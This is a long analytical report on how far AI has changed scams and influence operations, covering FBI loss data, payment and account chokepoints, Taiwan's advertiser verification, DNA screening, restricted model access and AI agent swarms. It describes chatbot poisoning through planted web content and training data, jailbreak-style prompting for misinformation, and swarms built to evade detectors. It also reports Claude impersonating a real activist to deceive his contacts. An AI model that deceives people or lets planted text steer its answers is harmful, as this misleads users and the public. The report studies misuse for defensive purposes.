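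Payment need not be the tightest limit on scams, even though AI has not changed it. Cryptocurrency lets victims send large sums across borders, and complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered over $75 billion through accounts linked to scams in four years. For the big syndicates, at least, moving money seems to have been affordable. Payment may be a much tighter limit for scammers who rely on cards or bank transfers, which is why cutting off payment processing is an attractive defence.

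| Step | What AI has changed | What still limits scammers |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | More varied opening messages | Advertising costs, accounts, platforms' enforcement |
| Translation | Staff can write fluently in languages they don't know | Little |
| Building trust | Faster replies, and some automated conversation | Labour, though forced labour was still cheaper than AI in 2025 |
| Final persuasion | Drafting and translation | Skilled staff |
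| Moving money | Little | Accounts, wallets, couriers and launderers |

### What the loss figures can and cannot show

If AI had made fraud much more effective, the losses should show it. The most detailed American figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025, people filed just over a million complaints and reported losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. The FBI labelled 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

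| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fraudulent requests for company payments) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
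| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud, where losses are unusually large, made up a much larger share of the AI-related complaints, so the difference does not show that AI doubles what a scammer can take. Within investment fraud, the average was about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall, a gap of 22%. Even that gap could exist because people who lose more look harder for an explanation.

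The label depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. Someone may recognise a fake video of a celebrity as AI but have no way of knowing that a model translated a romantic message. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would look the same if most of the scams had not used AI.

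Other evidence suggests that the FBI is probably right. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. Gressel and colleagues asked some workers from this industry about AI, and all of them used ChatGPT daily. AI may therefore have played some part in most of the $7.2 billion, many times the $893 million lost in cases where victims noticed or suspected AI. But many of those victims might have lost just as much to a worker with a script and an older translation tool, so neither figure is an estimate of how much AI added to losses.

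Reported losses were already climbing quickly before ChatGPT was widely used, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, so the rise over time does not show how much AI has contributed. The FBI did not record AI involvement in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier AI figure to compare with. Reported losses can also rise because more people report them, because cryptocurrency makes payment easier, or because platforms sell more fraudulent advertising.

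Even the total covers only what people reported to one agency, and many victims are too ashamed to tell anyone. The FBI's listed crime types account for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints and about $799 million of the $893 million. Messages that the "Date Bait" operators typed into ChatGPT suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

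To find out how much AI adds to a scam, researchers would need to know how many people the scam contacted, how many replied and how much they paid, before and after the scammers started using a model. Kanich and colleagues obtained most of those numbers for one spam campaign in 2008, but nobody seems to have published equivalent numbers for a scam that uses AI.

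## What happens when a channel is closed or a model is withheld

Banks, platforms and governments have each cut off something that spammers, scammers or propagandists need, and in several cases researchers recorded what happened next. If attackers cannot replace what they lost, harm falls and stays down. If they can, it recovers or moves to a place where the input is still available. The benefit is therefore:

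net fall in harm = fall where the rule applies − rise everywhere else

Most of the evidence covers only the fall in abuse after a channel is closed, and often only the first few weeks of it. Few of the cases involve AI, but AI-assisted attackers use the same banks, phone numbers and advertising systems as other attackers.

### Cutting off card payments

In 2011, online sellers of counterfeit pills and software took most of their money by payment card. To do so, each seller needed a merchant account at a bank that agreed to process its card payments. Few banks would do this, and a study that year found that just three handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of spam emails. Some of the same researchers then measured what happened when sellers lost these accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) placed 676 orders with 40 sales networks over two years, and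 429 went through.

Researchers expected banks to be much harder to replace than anything else a spammer uses. A spammer can replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but a seller who loses a bank may need weeks to find another. Banks also hold back part of a risky seller's revenue, commonly 10% for three to six months, and a seller whose account closes may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fees also suggest that banks willing to serve these sellers are scarce. A high-risk seller might pay 10% or more of each sale, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary shop, although part of that difference covers the bank's own risk of refunds and fines.

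From November 2011, brand owners bought goods from these sellers and complained to the card network, which identified the bank that took the money and could fine it. The seller's account almost always disappeared within 30 days. The researchers compared 48 accounts that disappeared after a complaint with 185 that disappeared without one, and recorded the result of their next attempt to buy from the same network of sellers.

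| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints drove the pharmacies away from their banks, but most found another bank. They were no more likely to stop selling than pharmacies that had received no complaint. The move still cost them money, and some made things worse by demanding photo identification from new customers to catch investigators. One of their advertisers said only about 10% of orders were now being completed.

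Software sellers did worse. After a complaint, six of their 16 accounts (38%) made no further sale to the researchers, but the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance. The sellers' own messages are better evidence. In late November 2011, one network told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A user of a Russian-language forum later wrote that all the software networks had closed, though at least two had kept their banks. One of the four banks that had handled most of these sales also got into trouble that month in an unrelated banking crisis, so the complaints may not have caused all of the disruption.

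McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference between the two trades to how persistently each was pursued. The software company behind the complaints pursued every network and each new account the network opened, so any bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble almost at once. Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were a larger and more profitable business. The data end in mid-2012, too early to show whether the software sellers eventually returned.

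The study provides good evidence that payment was a scarce input for people who sold counterfeit goods by card, but weaker evidence about the fraud described in the previous section. Some software sellers tried Bitcoin after losing their banks, apparently without success. Cryptocurrency is now a common way to pay scammers, though, and closing merchant accounts would do little to stop those payments.

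### The price of a fake account

Most platforms verify new users by sending a code to a phone number. Some businesses own large banks of SIM cards and sell the use of their numbers to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced an index of the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

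| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

A Japanese phone number costs about 60 times as much as a Russian one. Sellers compete with one another, so the high price suggests that Japanese numbers are hard to obtain. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require buyers to show photo identification. Regulation can evidently make an account many times more expensive.

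Whether expensive phone numbers protect a country's users depends on the platform. Facebook users usually can't tell where an account was registered, so an operator can buy a cheap number in one country and post to people in another. Japan had many scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in 2024 despite its expensive numbers. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the number and its country code, so a campaign aimed at one country needs numbers from there. Accounts on these two apps cost an average of $1.02 and $0.89 worldwide, compared with about $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X and Instagram.

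Prices before elections follow the same pattern. The researchers examined eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. The price rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but they found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations were buying more accounts, but they did not observe the buyers, and scammers might also want more accounts when an election is near. A 15% rise is also a small obstacle, since it would add about $150 to the cost of 1,000 WhatsApp accounts at the worldwide average price.

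These prices complicate the claim that distribution is the expensive part of propaganda. By Musser's estimates, an American phone verification costs less than one human-written post and about as much as ten AI-written ones. If the account lasts for 100 posts, the verification adds about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each post. Keeping an account from being noticed costs more than opening it, but accounts are not scarce in most countries. The operations that OpenAI exposed had plenty of accounts and few followers, which suggests that an audience was harder to get than accounts.

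Removing accounts has had a large but brief effect. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues studied 27 merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts and were responsible for 10% to 20% of all accounts Twitter later flagged for spam. The researchers bought accounts and used them to build a program that recognised others from the same source. It found several million, and Twitter disabled 95% of them. When the researchers bought more accounts immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended on arrival, but two weeks later that share had fallen to 50%.

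The account sellers did not change their prices. But if they gave no refunds, a buyer had to pay for ten accounts to get one that worked, so the real price of a working account rose about tenfold. Two weeks later, a buyer had to pay for only two, and the real price was down to about twice the original. Account sellers could replace their stock much faster than counterfeiters could replace a bank.

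Laws and police raids have also reduced the supply, though it is less clear what they achieved. Russia banned the registration of accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications. Vendors in Russia still sold numbers from other countries, so the ban displaced the trade. In October 2025, Europol broke up a network that rented out SIM cards. According to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025), police carried out 26 raids, arrested seven people and seized more than 40,000 active SIM cards. Those figures indicate the size of the network but not how soon its customers found another supplier. The Cambridge index could help answer that, because a lasting shortage should cause a lasting rise in price. Its creators also propose using it to assess the law against SIM farms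 that Britain passed in April 2025.

### Making advertisers prove who they are

Taiwan provides before-and-after evidence on advertising. In 2023 it ordered platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products, and in 2024 it extended the rule to all advertisers. Citing internal documents, Reuters (carried by Carrier Management, 2025) reports that Meta faced a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

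Estimates of the effect differ widely. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says that stricter regulation cut investment scam advertisements by 96% and impersonation advertisements by 94% over the past year. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and in Singapore, which has a similar rule, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%.

The gap is partly because the ministry reported on two kinds of scam over a longer period. Taiwan had also introduced its own AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platforms, along with a website where citizens could report them. Verification alone probably could not have produced a fall of 96%. One Meta analysis found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that compares total amounts, unverified advertisers produced two-thirds of the problematic advertising, so blocking all of them would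 have cut it by at most 67%.

Such counts can also mislead. When Japan considered a similar rule, Meta's staff worked out which searches Japanese officials were running in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Within months, the staff were finding none on some days. This removed real scams, and Meta says there was nothing misleading about it, but it reduced the number of scams officials could find more than the number users saw. Reuters does not list Taiwan among the places where Meta later used this tactic, and the ministry's method of counting is not public.

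According to the same documents, many scammers aim an advertisement at several countries at once. If Meta can't show it in Taiwan, its system spends the money on showing it more often in the others. A document from March 2025 said that revenue was "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move with it. Only scammers who targeted Taiwan alone would have had to stop or pass the check.

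Meta did not put a number on this displacement, but a rough calculation shows how it could offset much of the rule's effect. Before the rule, advertisements that broke Meta's policies on scams and banned products brought in about $342 million a year in Taiwan. A 29% cut would remove about $99 million. If two-thirds of that money moved to other countries (a share invented for illustration), the net fall would be only about $33 million, and the displaced scams would take money from people in those countries instead.

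A Reuters report reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes describes a test that is consistent with this. In 2025 a reporter placed mock advertisements for an investment with impossible returns. Meta's system would not accept Taiwan or Singapore as destinations, but it ran the advertisements in other markets, including the United States, Britain and India. In four days they drew well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries. Verification seems to have kept this advertiser out of only the two markets that required it.

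Meta's staff concluded that verifying advertisers would mostly relocate scams unless the company did it worldwide. They estimated that a worldwide system would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or about $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Who counts as low-risk matters a great deal, because a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $20 billion, more than the $16 billion it once projected it would earn from scams and banned goods in 2024.

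ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law. The Commission found millions of deceptive advertisements, which people in the EU had seen billions of times, and asked for stronger checks on who is behind them. Meta rejects the finding and says it removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year. These figures do not show whether users now see fewer scams than before verification expanded. Most of the effect of Meta's crackdown on Chinese advertisers disappeared after the crackdown ended, which is a reason to keep measuring.

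### Screening orders for DNA

The equivalent control in biology applies to companies that make DNA to order. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule. Companies that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening is meant to stop someone who has a design, whether from a model or a textbook, from obtaining the material.

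Screening began as voluntary and was still mostly voluntary in the United States and Europe at the end of 2025. An American framework from 2024 applied to purchases made with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening.

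The usual estimate of screening coverage comes from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen. It has said that they represent about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. This is the industry's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much screening reduces risk. Taiwan's experience with advertisers suggests that the remaining 20% could account for much more than 20% of the risk, because people with bad intentions have more reason than ordinary scientists to care which companies screen.

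Nobody can measure screening's effect on harm the way researchers did for spam, because biological attacks are so rare. Suppose that, without screening, somebody would attempt an attack with ordered DNA once every 20 years on average. Even if screening did nothing, there would be a nearly 80% chance of no attempt in any five-year period. Five years without an attempt would therefore be almost no evidence that screening works. Researchers can use test orders to measure how often companies catch a dangerous request, but not how many attackers gave up or what they did instead.

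### Keeping the strongest models from the public

AI developers can also withhold the model. In 2025 and 2026 some began to limit their most capable systems, or the least restricted versions of them, to people they had vetted. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so that they could find and fix flaws. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, relaxes some restrictions for security professionals who verify their identity. In 2025 OpenAI also created a programme for vetted life-science institutions whose legitimate work its safeguards would otherwise block.

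There is little direct evidence of what withholding a model prevents. None of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases used its strongest models for hacking, as one would expect if the restrictions on those models were working. But the attackers did serious damage with weaker models, breaking into many organisations. It is unknown how much more they would have done with the strongest ones.

Evidence from refusals and small barriers is mixed. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, although it reached almost nobody. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer cloned voices after ElevenLabs began charging a dollar and could link each user to a payment. The Chinese operators were experienced and had other models to use, whereas the people cloning voices may have been more casual, and some may have disliked being identifiable. Withholding a model probably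 works best against people who have few alternatives or are not very determined.

Specialised biological models often cannot be withheld because they are already open-source. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The surveyors assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how restricted it was, which suggests that developers were not generally holding back the riskier ones. The developers of Evo 2, an open model that learns from DNA sequences, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of it by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect humans from its training data, but later researchers found that this did not reliably keep dangerous capabilities out.

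### How much time withholding buys

Guarding a model, even perfectly, protects the public only until the developer releases it, a competitor releases something similar or an open-weight model catches up. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. Both estimates are of general ability, and the gap in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter.

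What a delay is worth depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose vetted companies use a new model to find a flaw in 10,000 machines and need 60 days to find it and publish a fix. Owners then start to install the fix, and attackers can exploit the flaw only once an open-weight model is good enough. The earlier formula for patching gives the number of machines still exposed at that point:

machines still exposed = 10,000 × 2^(−(L − 60)/h)

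L is the lag of open-weight models in days, and h is the number of days owners take to patch half of the remaining machines.

| Lag of open-weight models | Half patched every 2 days | Every 20 days | Every 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 3,500 | 7,100 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 300 |

With a lag of three months, withholding the model protects organisations that patch quickly but does much less for the rest. A lag of a year would protect nearly everyone. If finding and fixing the flaw took more than three months, a three-month lag would protect nobody. The example is optimistic because publishing a fix alerts attackers to the flaw, and some can exploit it without an advanced model.

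A delay in biology has no such automatic benefit, because nothing equivalent to a patch permanently removes the danger. Three months might allow a few more DNA companies to start screening orders, but governments have spent years discussing whether to require it. Once an open-weight model with the same ability is released, its developer cannot recall it, and any remaining protection has to come from the difficulty of obtaining materials, equipment and skill.

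### Where the effects lasted

None of these studies measured the intervention's effect on victims' losses. The study of the campaign against counterfeit software comes closest to showing a lasting fall, but it covers less than a year.

| What somebody restricted | Result | Did it last or move? |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments for counterfeit software | Many sellers closed | Sales were still disrupted in mid-2012, when the data end |
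| Card payments for online pharmacies | Most sellers changed banks | Displacement, at a cost to the sellers |
| Fake Twitter accounts | 90% of newly bought accounts were dead on arrival | Half worked again within two weeks |
| Unverified advertisers in Taiwan | Fewer scam advertisements there | Some moved to other countries, and nobody has published how many |
| DNA orders | No measured effect on harm | Unknown |
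| Access to the strongest models | No comparison with and without restrictions | Unknown, and limited by the open-weight lag |

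## Whether more capable AI can create its own reach

On the distribution view, a model's skill and its user's reach are separate inputs, so a better model improves the message without enlarging the audience. Cyberattack is already a partial exception, since a model that finds an unknown flaw may also give its user a way in. Something similar could happen in persuasion if AI attracted an audience by itself. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might run fake personas that real people choose to follow. Popular chatbots already have an audience, and anyone who can shape their answers can use it. A companion chatbot that someone uses for months may also earn more trust than a single message.

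### What changes if reach depends on the model

Suppose a propagandist targets 1,000,000 people, reaches 2% of them and persuades 1% of those reached. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if a better model raises one or both rates by half.

| Case | People reached | Conversion rate | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Better persuasion only | 20,000 | 1.5% | 300 |
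| Wider reach only | 30,000 | 1% | 300 |
| Both | 30,000 | 1.5% | 450 |
| Both, but platforms then remove half the reach | 15,000 | 1.5% | 225 |

Raising both rates by half more than doubles the total. Of the 250 extra people, 100 come from better persuasion, 100 from wider reach and 50 from the combination of the two. An experiment that supplied the audience would measure only the better persuasion, so a forecast based on it would be 100 extra people.

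When the changes are small, the percentages roughly add up:

growth in people persuaded ≈ growth in reach + growth in conversion rate

If a new model improved reach by 3% and conversion by 2%, the total would rise by about 5%. The distribution view amounts to a prediction that the gain in reach will stay close to zero as models improve.

### Invented people with real followers

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) makes the best-known case against that prediction. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal, adjust to how people respond and need little human oversight. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same message, which made them easy to spot and dull to follow.

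Schroeder, Cha and colleagues illustrate the limits of earlier influence campaigns with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think the cost and slow pace of human operators were part of the problem, and that AI could remove both. But the audience may also have been concentrated because that 1% already wanted such material, in which case a thousand better personas might have reached only the same people.

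A swarm would make two steps of the harm chain easier. Likeable personas could gain reach by winning followers. They could also raise the conversion rate by appearing to agree with one another, because people give more weight to a view that many others seem to have reached independently. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms, media and governments respond.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), writing for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, go further in *Beyond Spam Bots* and argue that such systems can already be built with commercial tools. They describe a health disinformation campaign in which AI agents reached more than 85,000 users in seven days, and 347 genuine users, about 0.4% of those reached, repeated its points. They do not explain how they told genuine users from fake ones, or whether the campaign ran on live platforms or in a simulation.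 They also had no comparison campaign run by people, so these numbers are weak evidence that AI produced the reach. Their other main result, that eight models produced misinformation for between 5.75% and 80% of adversarial prompts, measures how easily someone can get a model to produce misinformation, not whether it reaches an audience.

There is better evidence that people will follow an AI account when they meet one. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants in a test network tended to follow a chatbot and also sought out human peers who agreed with it. About 51% said afterwards that they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22% of a control group that had no bot, so suspicion did not stop the bot from influencing people. However, the researchers had built the network and the bot was steering people towards accurate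 beliefs, so a bot pushing falsehoods to strangers might do worse.

AI agents have now run real influence campaigns, though crude ones. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported, in a story carried as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used agents built on Chinese open-weight models to open fake accounts and post from them. According to the story, American officials said it was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign.

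The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that IntelEye, a firm in Tel Aviv, said it bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, and a co-founder said they were not very successful. IntelEye says it was doing defensive research, so it had reason to play down the effect. Even so, the agents depended on accounts that the firm had to buy.

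Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) allows a rough comparison across operations, because every covert network it describes used generative AI in some form.

| Network | Known use of AI | Followers on Facebook pages | Followers on Instagram | Spending on ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Invented experts with matching photos, videos and biographies | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |
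| Ukraine and Bulgaria | Articles for fake local news sites | Not given | 500 | Not given |
| Armenian election (Russia) | Videos of invented people | 9,600 | 10,400 | Not given |
| France and Spain | Not specified | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Israeli influence-for-hire network | Automated comments on its own main accounts | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |

The fake think tank had some of the most elaborate personas and the smallest following. It spent about $16 on advertising for each follower, while the network in France and Spain spent about 11 cents. The think tank may have wanted views more than followers, but its convincing invented experts did not attract many followers.

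The Israeli network is the strongest case for the idea that AI can create its own reach. It had about 280,000 followers after spending almost nothing on advertising, and it used AI to write comments that made its accounts look popular. But Meta does not say how many of the followers were real people or how many came because of the comments, so the accounts may have built their following in some other way.

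*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), a study of X, also complicates the evidence from "Fish Food", where the account's size seemed to decide how many people saw a tweet. It found that AI-generated misinformation tended to come from smaller accounts than other misinformation did but was still more likely to go viral. If so, something about the content made up for the lack of followers. The study relied on Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. Users are unlikely to correct a post that hardly anyone has seen, so the sample probably leaves out most of the small accounts' posts that failed to spread. The AI-generated posts were also more entertaining and less believable than ordinary misinformation, so wider reach may have come with a lower conversion rate.

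Most new cases in which AI mainly supplied volume look like the earlier failures. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines for semi-automated video channels. It found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. A Kenyan operator who ordered political tweets in batches of 50 failed to reach real people.

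As of October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues had found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale (*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, 2026). They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, accounts and credibility while AI supplies volume and translation. As evidence of autonomous swarms, they would look for accounts that keep a consistent identity, share information, and redistribute work after a platform removes some of them.

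Those signs would confirm that swarms exist, but even a well-organised swarm may have no readers. To confirm that capability creates reach, researchers would have to show that new accounts with no advertising or bought followers gain more genuine followers when a stronger model runs them.

### Chatbots that already have the audience

More than a billion people use AI, and they bring their own questions to it. A popular assistant therefore avoids the trouble that the advertised chatbots of 2025 had in getting people to start a conversation. Anyone who can shape the assistant's answers has both an audience and a way to reach them.

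The developer or owner, or a government with power over them, is best placed to do this. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* (Freear, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that censors itself as it answers. An employee may also be able to do it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began answering unrelated questions with claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

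A small slant in a popular chatbot's answers could affect many people. Suppose the chatbot has a billion users, one in ten asks about a disputed political subject, and a slanted answer changes one mind in 1,000. The slant would then change 100,000 minds without any spending on advertising. These figures are invented, and a real slant might change no minds or many more than 100,000.

Users noticed the Grok replies almost at once because they were so out of place. It is harder to notice when a chatbot leaves out an awkward fact, though researchers can put the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers. The risk of losing customers also deters owners in a competitive market, but only weakly where the state decides which chatbots people may use.

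Capability does create reach for AI assistants, because people choose the ones that work well. But that reach goes to the developer, after years of investment, and not to an outsider with an equally good open-weight model.

Outsiders can instead try to influence the text a popular chatbot draws on. The main suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish the same articles at hundreds of web addresses. The sites are awkward to use and few people visit them, so Schroeder, Cha and colleagues infer that they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI models. That inference is reasonable, but it only indicates what the operators want.

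Two tests of whether this content appears in chatbots' answers produced very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time. Later that year Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed.

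Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard worded some neutrally, but others assumed that the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to help spread it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues think the bad answers came mainly from subjects on which reliable sources had published little, so the chatbot had nothing better to draw on. If they are right, a planted claim works best on subjects few people ask about, which limits its reach. That limit is weaker for breaking news, when many people ask about an event before reliable reports exist.

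Both tests used models from 2025. In February 2026, The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* still reported that chatbots occasionally link directly to material from foreign influence operations. It gave no rate for this, so it doesn't show which test was closer to ordinary use.

Planted or state-controlled text can also affect a model during training. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite work by Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in collections of training text. When Waight and colleagues trained open-weight models further on such material, the models became more favourable to Chinese institutions and leaders. This is good evidence that such text can change a model, but weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, because their developers mix it with a vast amount of other text and then train the model again to behave as they want.

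The evidence lacks a measurement from ordinary use. The most useful figure would be the share of real users' questions that get an answer containing a planted claim, before and after the claim appeared online. Developers have the conversations needed to calculate this, but outside researchers mostly lack access to them.

### Companions and slow persuasion

People use companion chatbots for friendship or romance, often for months. Long contact could raise the conversion rate, because people listen to a source they trust. It would also make reach easier to maintain, because the operator does not have to find users again if they keep coming back.

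Returning matters because most of a single conversation's effect fades within ten months, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points and half of the remaining effect disappears each month. After six months a single conversation has left 0.2 points. If the person has the same conversation every month, the effect just after each one approaches:

10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points

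This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, since people get bored and those easiest to persuade have already shifted their views. But even if repeated conversations only maintained the original 10-point shift, that would be far more than what remains after a single conversation.

The closest experiment is the romance-scam trial by Gressel and colleagues, in which an AI earned more trust than human partners did. But the trial lasted only a week, and participants thought they were writing to a human, whereas users of AI companions normally know they are talking to a machine.

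In a longer 2025 trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. This may be because lonelier people chose to use it more, and the trial did not test whether dependence made anyone easier to persuade.

Freear cites a study in which ChatGPT outscored people on a test of emotional awareness, and worries that a sympathetic chatbot could draw people deeper into their own worldview. But Freear also argues that technology often needs a human face to be believed. When a media channel sympathetic to an Islamic State affiliate began using AI newsreaders, some of the group's supporters objected.

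An Iranian opposition campaign got around that problem by using an activist's existing relationships. Anthropic reports that the operators had Claude pose as the activist, a real person, in live political conversations with the activist's own contacts, who apparently did not know. The campaign also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of these contacts at once. Because the trust and the contact list existed before the AI was involved, the case is evidence that a model can exploit relationships, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can build them.

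Anyone hoping to persuade people through a companion also has to get them to adopt it, unless they own or take over a popular one. The greatest danger therefore comes from the same people who could slant a general chatbot. In a convincing test, researchers would have people use a companion for months, have it recommend something that requires money or effort, and compare their response with that of people who get the same recommendation from an unfamiliar chatbot.

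### What might cancel the gain

Meta says it still catches AI-run networks through account behaviour and technical traces, which better writing does little to hide. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that X identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts in August, about 200 of which were posting against AI. In the earlier table, a platform that halves an operation's reach cancels almost all of the gain from a better model.

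However, companies can count only the fake accounts they catch, and the 200,000 were already on X before it found them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect agents with varied habits to avoid detectors that look for accounts acting alike, and note that fake activity can raise the engagement figures from which platforms earn money. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) found that looking at patterns across users, times and topics picked out small AI campaigns that single messages might not reveal. But the test used campaigns created for the purpose, and nobody was changing tactics to escape detection. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* predicts that large companies such as Meta will cope but that smaller platforms that rely on checking the text itself will struggle.

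Campaigns compete for limited attention, so a better model increases a propagandist's reach most when rivals lack it. If rivals get the model too, much of that gain disappears, although each campaign may still persuade a larger share of its readers.

Some operators already behave as if they don't need more content. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* examined pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found them trying to stand out from poor AI material. Cyber Security News reports from the same research that both countries' operators halved the number of posts while improving their quality. They also reused old accounts for new campaigns instead of having agents create new ones, which fits the idea that established accounts are scarcer than text. However, Two Six identified the accounts with its own software, so some of the apparent drop in posts could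 be activity that had become harder to recognise.

Writing better posts is still a use of capability, and it may bring in more readers. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is an open question whether campaigns that have improved in both quantity and quality change public opinion.

Trust in known sources may be the most durable obstacle, because people have more reason to ignore strangers when convincing fake ones are common. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect users and ranking systems to fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would make invented personas less useful and real people's accounts, whether hired or hijacked, more valuable, so influence campaigns might spend less on writers and more on people who already have an audience.

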